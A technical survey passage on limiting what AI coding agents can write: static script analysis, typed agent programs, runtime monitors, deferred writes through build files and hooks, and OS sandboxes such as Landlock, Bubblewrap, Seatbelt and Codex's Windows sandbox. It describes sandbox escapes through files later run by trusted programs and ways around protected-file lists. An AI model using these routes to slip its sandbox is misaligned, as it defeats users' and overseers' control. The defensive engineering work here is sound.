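The shell is much harder to analyse because it can express any computation and most of its commands are separate programs. Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues (2020) tried to analyse it on a large scale in *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages*, as part of the CoLiS project. They studied the scripts that the Linux distribution Debian runs when someone installs, upgrades or removes a package. These scripts run with full administrator rights, and a faulty one can delete files that belong to other packages. The study covered 28,814 scripts from 12,592 packages,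 with an average length of 15 lines.

The CoLiS tools parse a script and translate it into a small language with precisely defined behaviour. They then use symbolic execution, running the script on a description that fits many possible disks instead of on one real disk. For a command that deletes /etc/rancid/lg.conf, the description splits into cases. In the successful case, the disk is unchanged except that lg.conf is gone. In another case, the path doesn't lead to an ordinary file, so the command fails and changes nothing. Each case records which names may differ before and after the command, which is the information E(a) requires.

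The researchers ran each package through nine scenarios, such as first installation or removal. The whole analysis took about half an hour on a large server, with a limit of 60 seconds per script.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Parsing | 99.9% of scripts |
| Translation into the CoLiS language | 77% of parsed scripts |
| Scenarios analysed completely | 45,456 of 113,328 (40%) |
| Scenarios analysed in part | 13,149 (12%) |
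| Scenarios with an unexpected final state | 19 |

Translation failed mainly on wildcards, some forms of variable, and advanced redirections. In the scenarios, 71% of failures came from commands or options the tools didn't support, and 28% from scripts they couldn't translate.

The project succeeded at finding bugs. Over about three years, Becker and colleagues reported 152 bugs, and Debian's developers had fixed 96 of them by the time of the paper. According to a later article, *The CoLiS Platform for the Analysis of Maintainer Scripts*, the share of fixed bugs has since passed two-thirds. But simple checks of the text found 95 of the 152 bugs, while symbolic execution found only five. One of those five was in a script that tried to delete a configuration file and would fail if a directory had the same name.

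A policy check has to meet a stricter standard than a bug finder, because every script it can't analyse needs a prompt or a refusal. A harness that could fully analyse 40% of scenarios would interrupt the user very often. Debian's scripts are also unusually easy to analyse. Only 3,008 of them have a variable whose value changes, none has a recursive function, and 93% of the while loops go through a list of a package's files. Wildcards and redirections, the features that stopped the translator, are probably at least as common in an agent's commands.

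Becker and colleagues proved that the CoLiS symbolic interpreter is sound, meaning that it describes every state a translated script can reach within set limits on loops and nested calls. They tested the translation from shell but couldn't prove it correct. Their model leaves out file permissions and symlinks along a path, and it assumes that no other process interferes. CoLiS therefore needs the same assumptions about links and concurrent changes as a patch checker, plus others about the shell.

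A proof about the translation would need a formal definition of the shell itself. None existed until Greenberg and Blatt (2019) published Smoosh in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (POSIX is the standard that defines the common Unix shell). The CoLiS interpreter then passed only 8 of their 161 tests, mostly because it lacked features such as heredocs. That was a fair measure of how far CoLiS was from a complete shell, although Greenberg and Blatt noted that its symbolic evaluator had already found numerous bugs.

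Even with a perfect model of the shell, an extractor must know what every command does to files. *Caruca* (2025) describes a tool that derives specifications of this behaviour automatically by running a command, tracing its system calls, and comparing the filesystem before and after. This could fill many of the gaps that stopped CoLiS. But these specifications cover only behaviour that occurred in the test runs, so an extractor that relies on them is sound only if the tests triggered every kind of effect.

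### Accepting only part of the shell

If most of the trouble comes from a few features, a harness can reject commands that use them. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) proposes ShellPlan, a checker that accepts only a strict subset of Bash. It compiles each command once into a plan of the programs to run and their arguments. It then checks the arguments against specifications of what each program may do, and starts the approved programs directly, without a shell. No second parser can then interpret the command differently, a benefit Codex also gained by having its checker and applier share a parser.

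Li proves that ShellPlan runs only the plan it has approved, and that the plan can touch only a bounded set of files. The bound depends on a list of assumptions and covers only programs with a specification. This works for programs like cp and wc, but a specification for Python would have to allow whatever a Python script can do.

The restriction does little to hinder capable models. Six frontier models completed all 36 runs of standard development tasks under ShellPlan. On a wider set of harmless tasks, a group of ten models that included several small ones completed 74 of 100, compared with 93 without the checker. The small models accounted for most of the drop.

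### Making the agent write typed programs

In Language-Based Agent Control, Zhou and colleagues go further and replace the shell with Haskell. The agent acts by writing programs, and a program's type shows what kinds of effect it can have. A function whose type is "text in, text out" can't open a file. Ordinary Haskell programs that use files have the type IO, which permits almost any effect, so the harness requires a narrower type that permits only approved operations.

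For file access this type is RIO, and a program that updates the version number in the README might look like this.

```
bump :: Path -> RIO ()
bump root = do
  text <- readRIO (root // "README.md")
  writeRIO (root // "README.md") (newVersion text)
```

A Path here is a capability, meaning a value that gives its holder access to one directory and everything under it. The agent's program can't create a Path from a string, because the library hides the way to do that. The program starts with a Path for the permitted directory and can only narrow it with the operator "//", which follows symlinks and refuses any result outside that directory. If the program passes a plain string such as "/etc/passwd" to readRIO, the program fails the type check and never runs. The model then receives the error message and can try again.

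The type check guarantees that every access goes through the library, so the program can affect only files in the permitted directory. This result is sound but coarse, since it doesn't list the individual files. The library determines the exact path while the program runs. This avoids the halting problem, because nobody has to predict which path a long computation will produce.

Zhou and colleagues also prove a soundness theorem, under which whatever the type system guarantees for ordinary programs also holds for programs that include agents. They treat the model as an arbitrary function that returns program text, so the proof doesn't depend on the model being competent or honest. They replace each request to the model with an ordinary function that obtains the text, checks its type, and either runs it or returns nothing. A generated program may itself call the model, up to a fixed depth,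 so the proof uses induction on that depth.

The theorem carries over existing guarantees but doesn't show that the file library is correct. Users have to trust that library, the type checker and Safe Haskell, which restricts the language by removing features that let a program evade its type. The published interface starts from one root directory and doesn't support exceptions, so the example policy would need an extra rule for .git. Because "//" resolves links before the read or write, the library may be vulnerable to a time-of-check race.

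The file library has no benchmark. The main evaluation used 21 tasks in a simulated Slack workspace, with policies about where information may flow. Four models completed between 8 and 10 tasks with the policies on, compared with 14 to 18 without them. When the researchers forced the agent to follow planted instructions, the policies stopped all the resulting violations. These numbers don't transfer to file access, where the rules are much simpler. The models also rarely struggled with the types, which is more relevant here. They needed 0.13 retries per run on average and failed to produce a program that passed in only 7 of 2,688 runs.

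*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to Scala. Its "safe mode" bans type casts and reflection because either could break the tracking of a program's permissions. A single library handles all access to files, processes and the network.

The weakness of both designs is that software projects already exist in other languages. Zhou and colleagues correctly argue that their agent doesn't need a separate interpreter for its own computations. But it still has to run the project's tests, compiler and release script, and the Haskell type checker doesn't restrict what release.py does. The operating system has to enforce the limits on those programs. Zhou and colleagues describe their method as complementary to such defences.

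Another option is to require a program's author to prove that it is safe. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) discusses proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that a simple checker can verify before the program runs. Undecidability doesn't prevent the checker from verifying a given proof, but it does mean that no automatic method can find a proof for every harmless program. Metere proposes attaching evidence of this kind to agent skills, so that a harness can check it without trusting the skill's author.

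### Why a monitor doesn't have to predict

Schneider's main subject is a different kind of mechanism, one that watches a program's steps and stops the program when the next step would break the policy. The class includes reference monitors and most operating-system protections. A mechanism of this kind has no information about what the program will do later or might have done with other input. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions:

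- It is possible to judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- Once part of a run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation occurs after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, which have the form "this bad thing never happens". One example is the rule against writes under .git, where the bad thing is an attempt to write there. A rule that every program must eventually get access to a file fails the third condition, because a program's turn may still come however long it has waited. A rule that a program's output must reveal nothing about a secret fails the first, because judging it requires asking what the output would have been with a different secret.

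Program Q from the earlier proof shows why the halting problem doesn't prevent a monitor from enforcing the policy. Nobody has a general method for determining in advance whether Q will write to .git/config, but the monitor doesn't need one. It lets Q run and blocks the write if Q attempts it. If Q's computation runs forever, Q never reaches the write, so there is nothing to block.

Hamlen and colleagues put static checking and runtime monitoring into one mathematical framework. A static checker, which must accept or reject every program before it runs, can enforce exactly the decidable policies. In principle, a monitor with the same information can enforce those too, since it could perform the same analysis as soon as the program starts. It can also enforce some undecidable policies. Hamlen and colleagues also corrected Schneider's class of enforceable policies, which was slightly too large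 because it included some policies that meet all the conditions but that no real monitor can enforce. A third approach, rewriting the program before it runs, can enforce some policies that neither of the others can.

| Policy | Exact check in advance | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| The program finishes within 100 steps | possible | possible |
| The program never writes under .git | impossible | possible |
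| The program eventually finishes | impossible | impossible |
| The program behaves as if a certain file didn't exist | impossible | impossible, but rewriting works |

In the last case, a rewriter can alter the program so that directory listings omit the secret file, without having to determine whether the file would have affected the original program's behavior.

Unlike advance checks, monitors usually slow a program down and may detect a violation late. If release.py updates the README and the change log before it tries to write under .git, a monitor stops it with the release half done, and someone has to repair or undo the changes. An advance check would have rejected the script before it changed anything. Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor observes every relevant step, can stop the program and is protected from it. These are largely the requirements for a reference monitor.

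A harness can also observe a command's effects before making them permanent. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a system that runs each command in a temporary layer over the filesystem, traces its system calls and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. Tether has to find W(a, s) only for the disk's current state, whereas a static extractor's list must cover W(a, s) for every allowed state.

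### Effects and intentions

Even a perfect list of affected files doesn't reveal the purpose of a change. Suppose an edit tool call changes only src/version.py. The extractor returns that one path, and the policy allows the write. The new text might be the correct version number, a careless mistake or deliberate sabotage, but the set of affected files, E(a), is the same in all three cases.

An advantage of a rule about paths is that the harness can enforce it without inferring the agent's motives. But the rule can't protect the quality of what the agent writes in permitted files. Sistla and colleagues exclude from Tether's guarantees any attack that breaks no rule about files or data flows, and argue that no formal safeguard could stop such attacks without also blocking useful work.

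Static analysis can't fill this gap by examining the agent. Metere separates the scripts in a skill, which have a fixed meaning that an analyser can study, from the language model whose output determines when they run. Analysing program text can't reveal the model's next action, which depends on its weights, the prompt and chance. An extractor can therefore describe the action the agent has proposed, but not the plan that action is part of.

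### Verdicts by type of action

The verdicts below cover only writes that happen while the action runs. If an action edits a file that another program later executes, the edit counts, but writes made when that file is executed are a separate problem.

| Action | Assumptions | Verdict on static extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Edit tool call | The path leads to the same file at the check and the write, and the file has no other hard-link name | Sound and exact |
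| Patch in the apply_patch format | As for the edit tool, for every path, plus a shared parser and working directory | Sound, with few extra files |
| Patch in Git's format | As above, and the checker handles renames, copies and new symlinks | Sound if the checker refuses whatever it doesn't recognise |
| Simple command, such as cp | The checker and the shell parse the line alike, the expected program runs, and its specification is complete | Sound and usually precise |
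| Shell script in a restricted subset | A correct translation, a specification for every command, and no interference from links or other processes | Sound within the subset, but many scripts fall outside it |
| Typed program with a file library | The type checker, the safe subset of the language and the library are correct | Sound for the permitted directory, with exact paths known only at run time |
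| make, a test suite or release.py | None that a harness can normally verify | Sound in general only if the answer is "any file" |

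## What happens when an edited file causes writes later?

The verdicts on static extraction cover only the writes that happen while an action runs. But much of what a coding agent writes is code that will run later. If code or configuration that the agent put in a permitted file later changes another file, that change is a deferred write. A test runner, a build tool, a Git hook, an editor extension or an automated pipeline on a server may trigger it, and only some of these run under the agent's limits.

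### One edit, three builds

Suppose Ana asks the agent to change the example project's build so that it records the size of the finished program. Her team keeps such reports in /work/reports, next to the project. The agent edits /work/app/build.py, adding a line that writes the size to ../reports/size.txt. The harness receives only the path /work/app/build.py, which is under the writable root and outside the carve-out, so the policy allows the edit. Nothing outside the workspace has changed yet. The outcome depends on who runs the build.

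| Who runs the build | Limits that apply | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, in its sandbox | The example policy | The operating system refuses the write to /work/reports |
| Ana, in an ordinary terminal | Ana's own permissions | The build writes /work/reports/size.txt |
| A build server, after Ana pushes the change | The server's permissions | The build writes to a reports directory beside the server's copy of the project |

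When the agent runs the build, a write caused by the edited file counts as the agent's own action, so the sandbox blocks it just as it would block release.py from writing under .git.

When Ana runs the build, the policy doesn't apply, because the harness didn't start her terminal. In this case she gets the report she asked for. But if the agent had got the path wrong or followed instructions planted by an attacker, the build would still have written to the wrong place. It would have been a confused deputy, using Ana's authority to carry out what the agent wrote.

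On the server, the path points to a different location because ".." leads to the parent of a different directory. A build server may also hold release-publishing keys that the agent never had.

A path rule applied to the edit can't distinguish these cases, since the edit is the same in all three. A checker that reads the new line could find ../reports/size.txt in it, but would still have to decide whether the write is acceptable, which it is if Ana runs the build but not if the agent does. In a longer script, the checker might miss the path, for the same reasons that static extraction fails elsewhere. In practice, a rule on build.py can either forbid the agent from editing the file or allow whatever the file does later.

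An edited file can cause writes later even if nobody starts a build. Zed's *Sandboxing*, part of the documentation for a code editor with a built-in agent, mentions a Makefile that the user later runs in the editor's ordinary terminal. It also mentions Rust procedural macros, which are project code that runs during compilation. The editor's language server, which finds errors and suggests completions, may run these macros automatically. Both the terminal and the language server are outside Zed's sandbox.

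### Read-only configuration

The most common defence is to stop the agent from writing to files that other programs treat as instructions. Anthropic explains in its sandbox documentation that a command that could edit Claude Code's configuration could grant itself permissions or add a Claude Code hook, which is a command that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox at set points in a session. The vendors protect different paths.

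| Safeguard | What it protects in the workspace | Can the user make an exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex sandbox | All of .git, plus .agents and .codex where they exist | By approving a run outside the sandbox |
| Zed sandbox | All Git metadata | Only by running the command without the sandbox |
| Claude Code sandbox | Hooks and configuration in .git, Claude Code's own settings, editor settings, shell startup files | Only by running the command outside the sandbox or turning off filesystem isolation |
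| Claude Code permission check | All of .git, plus a long list of editor, package-manager and build settings | By approving the write, in modes that ask |

Codex and Zed make the whole .git directory read-only. If .git is a file that points to a directory elsewhere, Codex protects that directory too. Zed users cannot approve writes to Git metadata for a sandboxed command, even if they have allowed writes everywhere else. But an ordinary commit has to write to .git, so an agent that needs to commit must run the command outside the sandbox, which removes the sandbox's other limits too.

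Claude Code's sandbox protects less of .git than Codex does. It denies writes to hooks and configuration, which can cause Git to run other programs, and leaves the rest writable so that commits work. This is the better compromise for deferred writes, but it gives the project's history less protection, so a user who shares the example policy's concern about .git would prefer Codex's rule.

These lists grow as products gain features. In the message for a change to Codex, Bolin explains that .codex joined .git on the list to prepare for letting projects have their own Codex settings. At first the protection worked only on macOS. The accompanying test checks that a sandboxed command can't write to Codex's settings file or to a Git hook. The protection depended on a developer noticing that the new feature allowed a previously ordinary file to change the agent's limits.

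Anthropic also offers its sandbox as a separate program, the sandbox runtime, which can enclose a whole Claude Code session. On macOS, the runtime checks for protected names at every write, but on Linux it builds its list of what to protect only once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the session creates later. Zed has a similar limitation on Linux.

### Why a list of names stays incomplete

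Claude Code's permission check has the longest of these lists. According to Anthropic, it includes the settings directories of VS Code and of the Rust build tool Cargo, the configuration files of several JavaScript package managers, and the files that define pre-commit checks. An allow rule in the user's settings can't approve writes to these paths in advance. The classifier reviews these writes in auto mode, and the user decides in modes that prompt.

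The list doesn't include Makefile or package.json, where JavaScript projects define their build and test commands. Both can start any program, and developers expect an agent to edit them, as they do build.py in Ana's project. The same is true of the project's tests and source code, which run whenever someone tests or starts the program. A complete list of files that can cause later writes would include most of the workspace.

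A protected file can also run code from unprotected files. A pre-commit hook typically runs the project's linter or tests, so an agent that can't change the hook can still change the code it runs. Anthropic warns of a similar problem with commands that users exempt from the sandbox. If an exempt tool acts on a file in the workspace, as Docker Compose does with its configuration file, the agent can write that file and then run the tool on it outside the sandbox. A narrower exemption reduces the problem, but the tool still runs with the user's full access.

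Protecting more names can disrupt more legitimate work, and the present lists already disrupt some. In Claude Code's sandbox, a git merge or git checkout fails if it has to replace a protected file. The user must then approve a second attempt outside the sandbox or run the command by hand. On Linux, the sandbox protects a file that doesn't exist yet by creating an empty read-only placeholder. If the session is killed before the sandbox removes the placeholder, Claude Code may later be unable to save the user's permission choices in that file.

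If Makefile, package.json and the tests were added to the list of protected files, many routine tasks would trigger a permission prompt. Anthropic reports that its sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to InfoQ (2026), and a much longer list would undo part of that reduction. The extra prompts might not add much protection either. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one the more they saw. It makes sense to protect files that an agent seldom needs to change and that other programs load automatically, and to handle the rest in another way.

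### Asking before the code runs

A harness can ask for approval when a program is about to use a file, instead of when the agent writes it. Claude Code does this for a project's configuration with a trust question at the start of a session. InfoQ describes reports that early versions read some of this configuration before the user had answered. In one case, a project's settings file defined a hook that could run at startup. The fix postponed reading and running the project's configuration until the user had decided.

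The prompt itself was adequate, and the only flaw was the order of the two steps. But a decision to trust a whole folder is also coarse, because the files in it can change afterward. Ana may have trusted /work/app in the morning, and by the afternoon the agent may have rewritten half of the build code there.

Under its "untrusted" setting, Codex asks for approval before running commands that can indirectly start other programs, including Git commands with options that override Git's configuration. This check covers only commands that Codex runs. Neither product can ask for approval before a build that Ana starts in her own terminal, unless she runs it through the harness.

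### Putting the helpers behind the same boundary

Another approach restricts the programs that read the files instead of the files themselves. In the second row of the table, the build could write to /work/reports only because Ana ran it outside the sandbox.

Many such programs belong to the harness itself. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* lists hooks, language servers, plugins' monitoring programs and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools). Claude Code runs all of these, as well as the command that produces its status line, with the user's full access, even when the sandbox is on. Zed's list of programs outside its sandbox includes extensions, tasks and the editor's own Git client.

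To cover them, Anthropic recommends running all of Claude Code inside the sandbox runtime, a container, or a virtual machine. NVIDIA goes further and advises developers to sandbox the entire editor and everything it starts, and to run these programs under a separate user account where possible. The same limits then apply whether the write was triggered by the agent or by a language server executing a macro.

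This boundary is the strongest of the defences on a single computer because it doesn't depend on recognising file names. But Claude Code has to write to its own configuration directory in the user's home, so the boundary must leave that directory at least partly open. Anthropic warns that a session able to write certain files there can leave hooks or permission rules that take effect the next time the user starts Claude Code without the boundary. Users have to deny writes to those files themselves.

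A container protects the rest of the computer while the agent works, but the project directory has to remain writable for the agent to do its job. If someone later opens that directory in an ordinary editor, the editor reads whatever the agent left there.

### Recording what the agent wrote, and reviewing it

Provenance is a record of where a file came from, which here means whether the agent wrote it. A harness could use this record to treat build.py differently after the agent edits it, for example by asking before it runs the next build outside the sandbox.

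Claude Code's auto mode already makes limited use of this idea. According to Anthropic, the classifier by default blocks the agent from irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session and from amending a commit it didn't create, but allows it to delete jobs it started. These rules give the agent more freedom with things it created, which is reasonable for deletion. For execution, the presumption should be the reverse, because nobody has checked the text that the agent has just written. The classifier does work that way for remote repositories, trusting those the project had when the session began but not any that the agent adds later.

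The harness can easily record edits made through the edit tool or patches, because it has an exact list of the changed files. For shell commands, it would have to compare the filesystem before and after, or trace the writes. The record also doesn't carry over when a compiler turns an edited source file into a program with another name, or when a build server receives the project's text without the harness's notes about who wrote it. Most importantly, a record doesn't stop anything by itself, because the Python interpreter runs build.py the same way regardless of who edited it.

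A record is most useful as a guide to review. Zed advises users to review the diff before they commit. Anthropic advises them to review the writable paths after an unattended run and, on Linux, anything the session created. Review would work well for Ana's build, because the one-line diff contains the path. It works less well for a large change where a function three files away determines the path.

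Review also has to happen before any program uses the edited file. A language server may process the file before anyone has reviewed the diff, which is why Zed suggests turning off language servers that execute project code. Staging would ensure that review comes first, because the harness would hold changes back until someone accepted them.

### When the code runs on another machine

None of the local boundaries apply on a build server, so a harness's last chance to intervene is the commit or push that sends the change there.

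Claude Code's classifier blocks a commit or push if the change would send secrets or sensitive data outside the repository when it runs, or would make a deployment expose more than before. Examples include a pipeline definition that hands a secret to a new destination and a setting that makes a published package more widely visible. The rule applies at the commit or push, whether or not that starts the pipeline. The classifier allows the change only if the user asked for that specific effect, and a general request to push isn't enough. The rule covers every branch. Before version 2.1.211, the classifier had only a different check, on pushes to the main branch.

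Unlike most of the defences, this one judges an edit by its later consequences. But it depends on the classifier's prediction of what code will do, and it mainly covers leaks and exposure. The change to build.py would presumably pass, because it doesn't send or publish anything.

The classifier also blocks the agent from merging a proposed change that no human has approved, approving its own proposals, or disabling automated checks. These rules are easier to apply because they don't depend on what the code does. But they don't cover pipelines that run as soon as someone pushes a branch, and Claude Code normally allows pushes to any branch of the repository in use.

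### How far should the policy reach?

In July 2026, Pillar Security reported that the sandboxes of Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity could be bypassed because trusted programs outside them later ran files written inside, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Cursor fixed a flaw in version 3.0.0. Techzine reports that OpenAI fixed one in Codex 0.95.0 and paid the researchers a bounty, and that an issue common to Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI has also been resolved. Google accepted two reports about Antigravity as valid but lowered their severity because it considered the flaws hard to exploit, and it didn't release patches.

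Pillar disputes Google's reasoning. The flaws require a developer to trust a malicious repository, which Pillar considers an everyday risk for people who use these tools. The dispute stems from a disagreement about what a sandbox should cover. Pillar counts anything the agent can write and the computer later trusts as within the agent's reach.

The vendors' documentation describes a narrower scope. OpenAI describes Codex's permission profiles as limits on the local commands that Codex runs for the user. Zed says it designed its sandbox to withstand an attacker who fully controls the project's files, and the same page lists the programs that the sandbox doesn't cover. Zed can set such a demanding goal because it makes no promise about the user's terminal or Git client.

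There is a good case for the narrow scope because the operating system can enforce it, engineers can test it, and it is clear which rule applied when a write fails. Building an agent's code also carries much the same risk as building a colleague's, and nobody expects a colleague's file permissions to govern what their code does on someone else's computer.

The argument for the broad scope is that it matches what people want. Ana chose a policy that denies writes outside /work/app because she didn't want the agent to cause changes there. If a build later puts an unwanted file in her home directory because of the agent's edit, that is a change she wanted to prevent, even though the agent's own process never touched the file. But enforcing such a policy would require control over every program that reads the project, including editors, terminals, Git and build servers that belong to other people.

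The policy would also need a way to decide which writes count as the agent's. Suppose the agent writes a line in build.py, a colleague changes the path in it to a wrong one a month later, and Ana runs the script. All three contributed to the resulting write. After a year of work by agents, almost every write by the project's programs would result partly from something an agent did, so the policy would in effect cover the whole project.

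A filesystem policy can therefore guarantee only the narrow scope, provided that the vendor says plainly which programs are outside it, as Zed does. Users can then widen the protection by running more programs under the policy. If Ana runs her builds under the example policy too, the first build after the agent's edit fails when it tries to write to /work/reports. She can check that the new line does what she asked for and grant access to that one directory.

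## What does an operating-system sandbox guarantee, and what does it cost?

Ana's build fails at /work/reports because the kernel, the core of the operating system, blocks the request. Programs can't write to the disk directly, so they have to open each file through the kernel, which checks the request against the sandbox's limits. Every process that a command starts inherits these limits, so one policy covers a shell command, the Python script it runs and the Git command that the script runs.

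### The guarantee as a condition

Su and Wen (2026), in *Learning CLI Agents with Structured Action Credit under Selective Observation*, use such a sandbox to train language models on command-line tasks, and they state its guarantee as a formula. P is the process that runs the agent's command, together with all its descendants, and W is the task's working directory. (The W(a, s) in the definition of soundness was something else, the set of files that an action writes.) For every command it accepts, the sandbox guarantees

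writes(P) ⊆ W.

An extractor has to produce a new list for each action, but a sandbox's set of permitted writes is fixed before the command starts, and the kernel blocks any write outside that set. This check doesn't use the text of the command. Su and Wen add similar conditions for reads, network access and running time.

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The kernel enforces its rules correctly. Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the documentation of the Linux mechanism that Su and Wen use, lists a fault, since fixed, that could let a process widen its access in complex arrangements of mounted directories.
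- The rules are complete, so they cover every kind of change that counts as a write. Landlock treats emptying a file as a separate right from writing to it. It can't yet restrict changes to a file's permissions, owner or timestamps, so "writes" here has to mean changes to files' contents and names.
- No program outside the sandbox writes at the agent's request. Zed blocks sandboxed commands from opening local sockets, the channels to background services such as a container daemon, because such a service could run commands outside the sandbox.

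The condition also doesn't protect the files in W, so under the example policy the agent can delete all the source code in /work/app. Before the sandbox starts, Su and Wen reject commands that match patterns for recursive deletion, because such a command could destroy the task's own files without breaking any rule.

### Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, lets a process restrict itself without administrator rights. The process first lists the kinds of action that the kernel should deny by default, then adds rules that allow some of them on particular files or directories. Finally, it gives up the ability to gain privileges and applies the restrictions to itself.

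Landlock ties access rights to inodes because one inode can have several names (Salaün, 2022, *Landlock LSM*). According to the documentation, a process also needs a special right to link or move a file into a different directory, and every ruleset withholds that right unless a rule grants it. Even when the process has that right, the file can't gain more access in its new directory than it had in the old one. A sandboxed process therefore can't make a read-only file writable by giving it a second name in the workspace.

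A process can't remove a ruleset once it has applied it. It can only add further layers, up to 16, and an access succeeds only if every layer allows it. But the kernel checks read and write rights when a process opens a file, so a file that was already open stays usable. The harness therefore has to apply the rules before the agent's command starts.

Landlock makes it awkward to keep a directory read-only inside a writable one. Within one layer, the kernel grants access if any rule along the path grants it, so a rule that makes /work/app writable also makes /work/app/.git writable, even if a narrower rule marks .git read-only. The harness could grant write access to the project's other files and folders one by one, but the agent then couldn't create a file at the top level of the project. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) reports that Codex used Landlock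 for its file limits on Linux in December 2025. Codex now uses Bubblewrap for policies with a read-only directory inside a writable one.

The protection also depends on the kernel version. For example, Landlock could not stop a program from emptying files until its third version. Salaün recommends a best-effort approach in which a program checks the Landlock version and drops any restrictions the kernel doesn't support. The sample code leaves the process unrestricted if Landlock is missing. That is suitable for an application that uses Landlock as an extra precaution, but a harness that is supposed to guarantee a policy should refuse to run the command.

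### Bubblewrap

Bubblewrap changes which files a process can see. It starts a command in a new mount namespace, a private view of the disk that is empty at first. The program that calls Bubblewrap lists the directories to add and marks which are read-only. For the example policy, a harness could add the whole disk as read-only, then /work/app as writable, then /work/app/.git as read-only. Each rule applies to a location in this view. The view is complete before the command starts, so to widen access, the harness starts the next command with a different view.

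According to its README, Bubblewrap has no security policy, and the level of protection is "entirely determined by the arguments", so it depends on the harness that writes them. The README also warns that a command could use anything visible in the sandbox to gain privileges, which is the third assumption again.

Bubblewrap usually depends on user namespaces, a kernel feature that lets ordinary users create such views. Ubuntu has restricted user namespaces since version 23.10 because attackers have often exploited them. Harnesses differ in what they do when Bubblewrap can't start. Zed may run the command without a sandbox and put a warning in the tool's output. On Windows Subsystem for Linux 1, which lacks user namespaces, Codex rejects commands that need Bubblewrap. Only refusing to run the command guarantees writes(P) ⊆ W, and a user who reads Zed's warning learns that the sandbox was missing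 after the command has run.

### Seatbelt on macOS

Apple's sandbox, Seatbelt, reads its rules from a written profile. In a design document for the Chromium browser, kerrnel and rsesek (2020) describe the profile language, which is a subset of the programming language Scheme. A profile can deny everything by default, then allow kinds of access to an exact path or to a path and everything beneath it. Codex generates a profile that allows writes under the writable roots but keeps .git read-only, so this exception needs no extra mechanism.

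Apple's manual page *sandbox(7)* (2010) states that new processes inherit their parent's sandbox. As with Landlock, the sandbox checks access when a process opens a file, and files that were already open remain usable. The page doesn't mention links. In *Restricting child process sandbox*, a thread on Apple's forum, a developer found that a process with a sandboxed parent can't set up its own sandbox. Landlock allows further layers, so a sandboxed test runner could confine its tests more tightly on Linux but apparently not on a Mac.

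Seatbelt's future is uncertain. Apple's *sandbox-exec(1)* (2017) marks the command that applies a profile as deprecated and directs developers to a feature for packaged apps. Codex and Zed still use the command. Schwarze (2026), in *sandbox-darwin.c*, shows that in August 2026 the developers of OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins, were asking Apple's developers for help moving to a current replacement. Apple has also never documented the profile language. kerrnel and rsesek describe the resulting trade-off for Chromium. A strict profile may break when Apple changes what its libraries access, and a loose one may permit something dangerous.

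### Building a sandbox for Windows

Windows had no comparable mechanism that suited a coding agent. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex users there had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Wiesen considered three existing features. AppContainer isolates apps whose needs are known in advance, but an agent may run any compiler or package manager. Windows Sandbox provides a disposable virtual desktop that is separate from the user's real project and tools, and it isn't available on Home editions. Integrity levels would have required marking the project as low-integrity, which would have let every other low-integrity program on the computer write to it.

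OpenAI built its own sandbox from two older parts of Windows. The first is the security identifier, or SID, an identity that can appear in a file's list of permissions. Codex creates a SID called sandbox-write that belongs to no real user. The second is a write-restricted token, which makes Windows allow a write only if both the user and at least one SID on the token's own list have permission. That list includes sandbox-write. Codex grants that SID write access to the workspace but explicitly denies it for protected paths such as .git.

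These rules are permissions on Ana's files, so they remain on the disk between commands. Applying or changing them can be slow on a large project, whereas on a Mac, Codex just writes another profile.

The first version of OpenAI's Windows sandbox didn't need administrator rights, but it couldn't reliably block network access because it relied on settings that programs could ignore. Windows Firewall could block it, but couldn't limit a rule to processes with the sandbox's restricted token. OpenAI therefore created two extra Windows accounts to run the agent's commands, one with network access and one without.

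This made the setup much more complicated. An administrator now has to approve it, and Codex has to store the accounts' passwords where the sandboxed commands can't read them. The new accounts can't read Ana's home folder by default, so Codex grants them read access to it and other common directories in the background. Codex also needs a separate program that runs as the sandbox account and starts each command, because Windows wouldn't let Codex start commands this way reliably from the user's own account.

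As of April 2026, Codex's sandbox on Windows couldn't enforce a policy with an unreadable directory, or with a writable folder inside a read-only one, so Codex refused to run under such a policy.

| Mechanism | What a rule attaches to | When the rule takes effect | How access can be widened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock | A stored file, or a directory and its contents | When the process applies the ruleset | Not for that process |
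| Bubblewrap | A place in the command's private view of the disk | Before the command starts | A new command with another view |
| Seatbelt | A path, or a path and everything beneath it | When the process enters the profile | A new command with another profile |
| Codex on Windows | Permissions stored with the files | At setup | Changing the permissions, which may be slow |

### Which tools does the sandbox cover?

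All of these mechanisms limit P and its descendants, but not the harness that started P. If an edit tool writes from the harness's own process, writes(P) ⊆ W still holds but doesn't cover everything the agent can change.

Zed's agent sandboxes two tools, the terminal and a tool that fetches web pages. Zed's permission settings govern the other tools, including those that edit files, but the operating system doesn't confine them. If an editing tool changes a file under .git, the protection therefore depends on Zed's own path check, which has to account for the different names and links that can lead to the same file. If a terminal command attempts the same change, the kernel checks it. Claude Code divides its tools similarly.

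Codex began sandboxing its patch applier in July 2025, and pull request 17674, from April 2026, kept it sandboxed but changed the method. The applier now sends its reads and writes to a filesystem layer, which can also create directories and copy or remove files. OpenAI explains that a request to this layer can include a sandbox policy. If the policy is read-only or limits writes to the workspace, Codex starts a small helper process to perform the operation, under the same kind of sandbox as a shell command. The sandbox should then block a forbidden write to .git whether it comes from a patch or a script.

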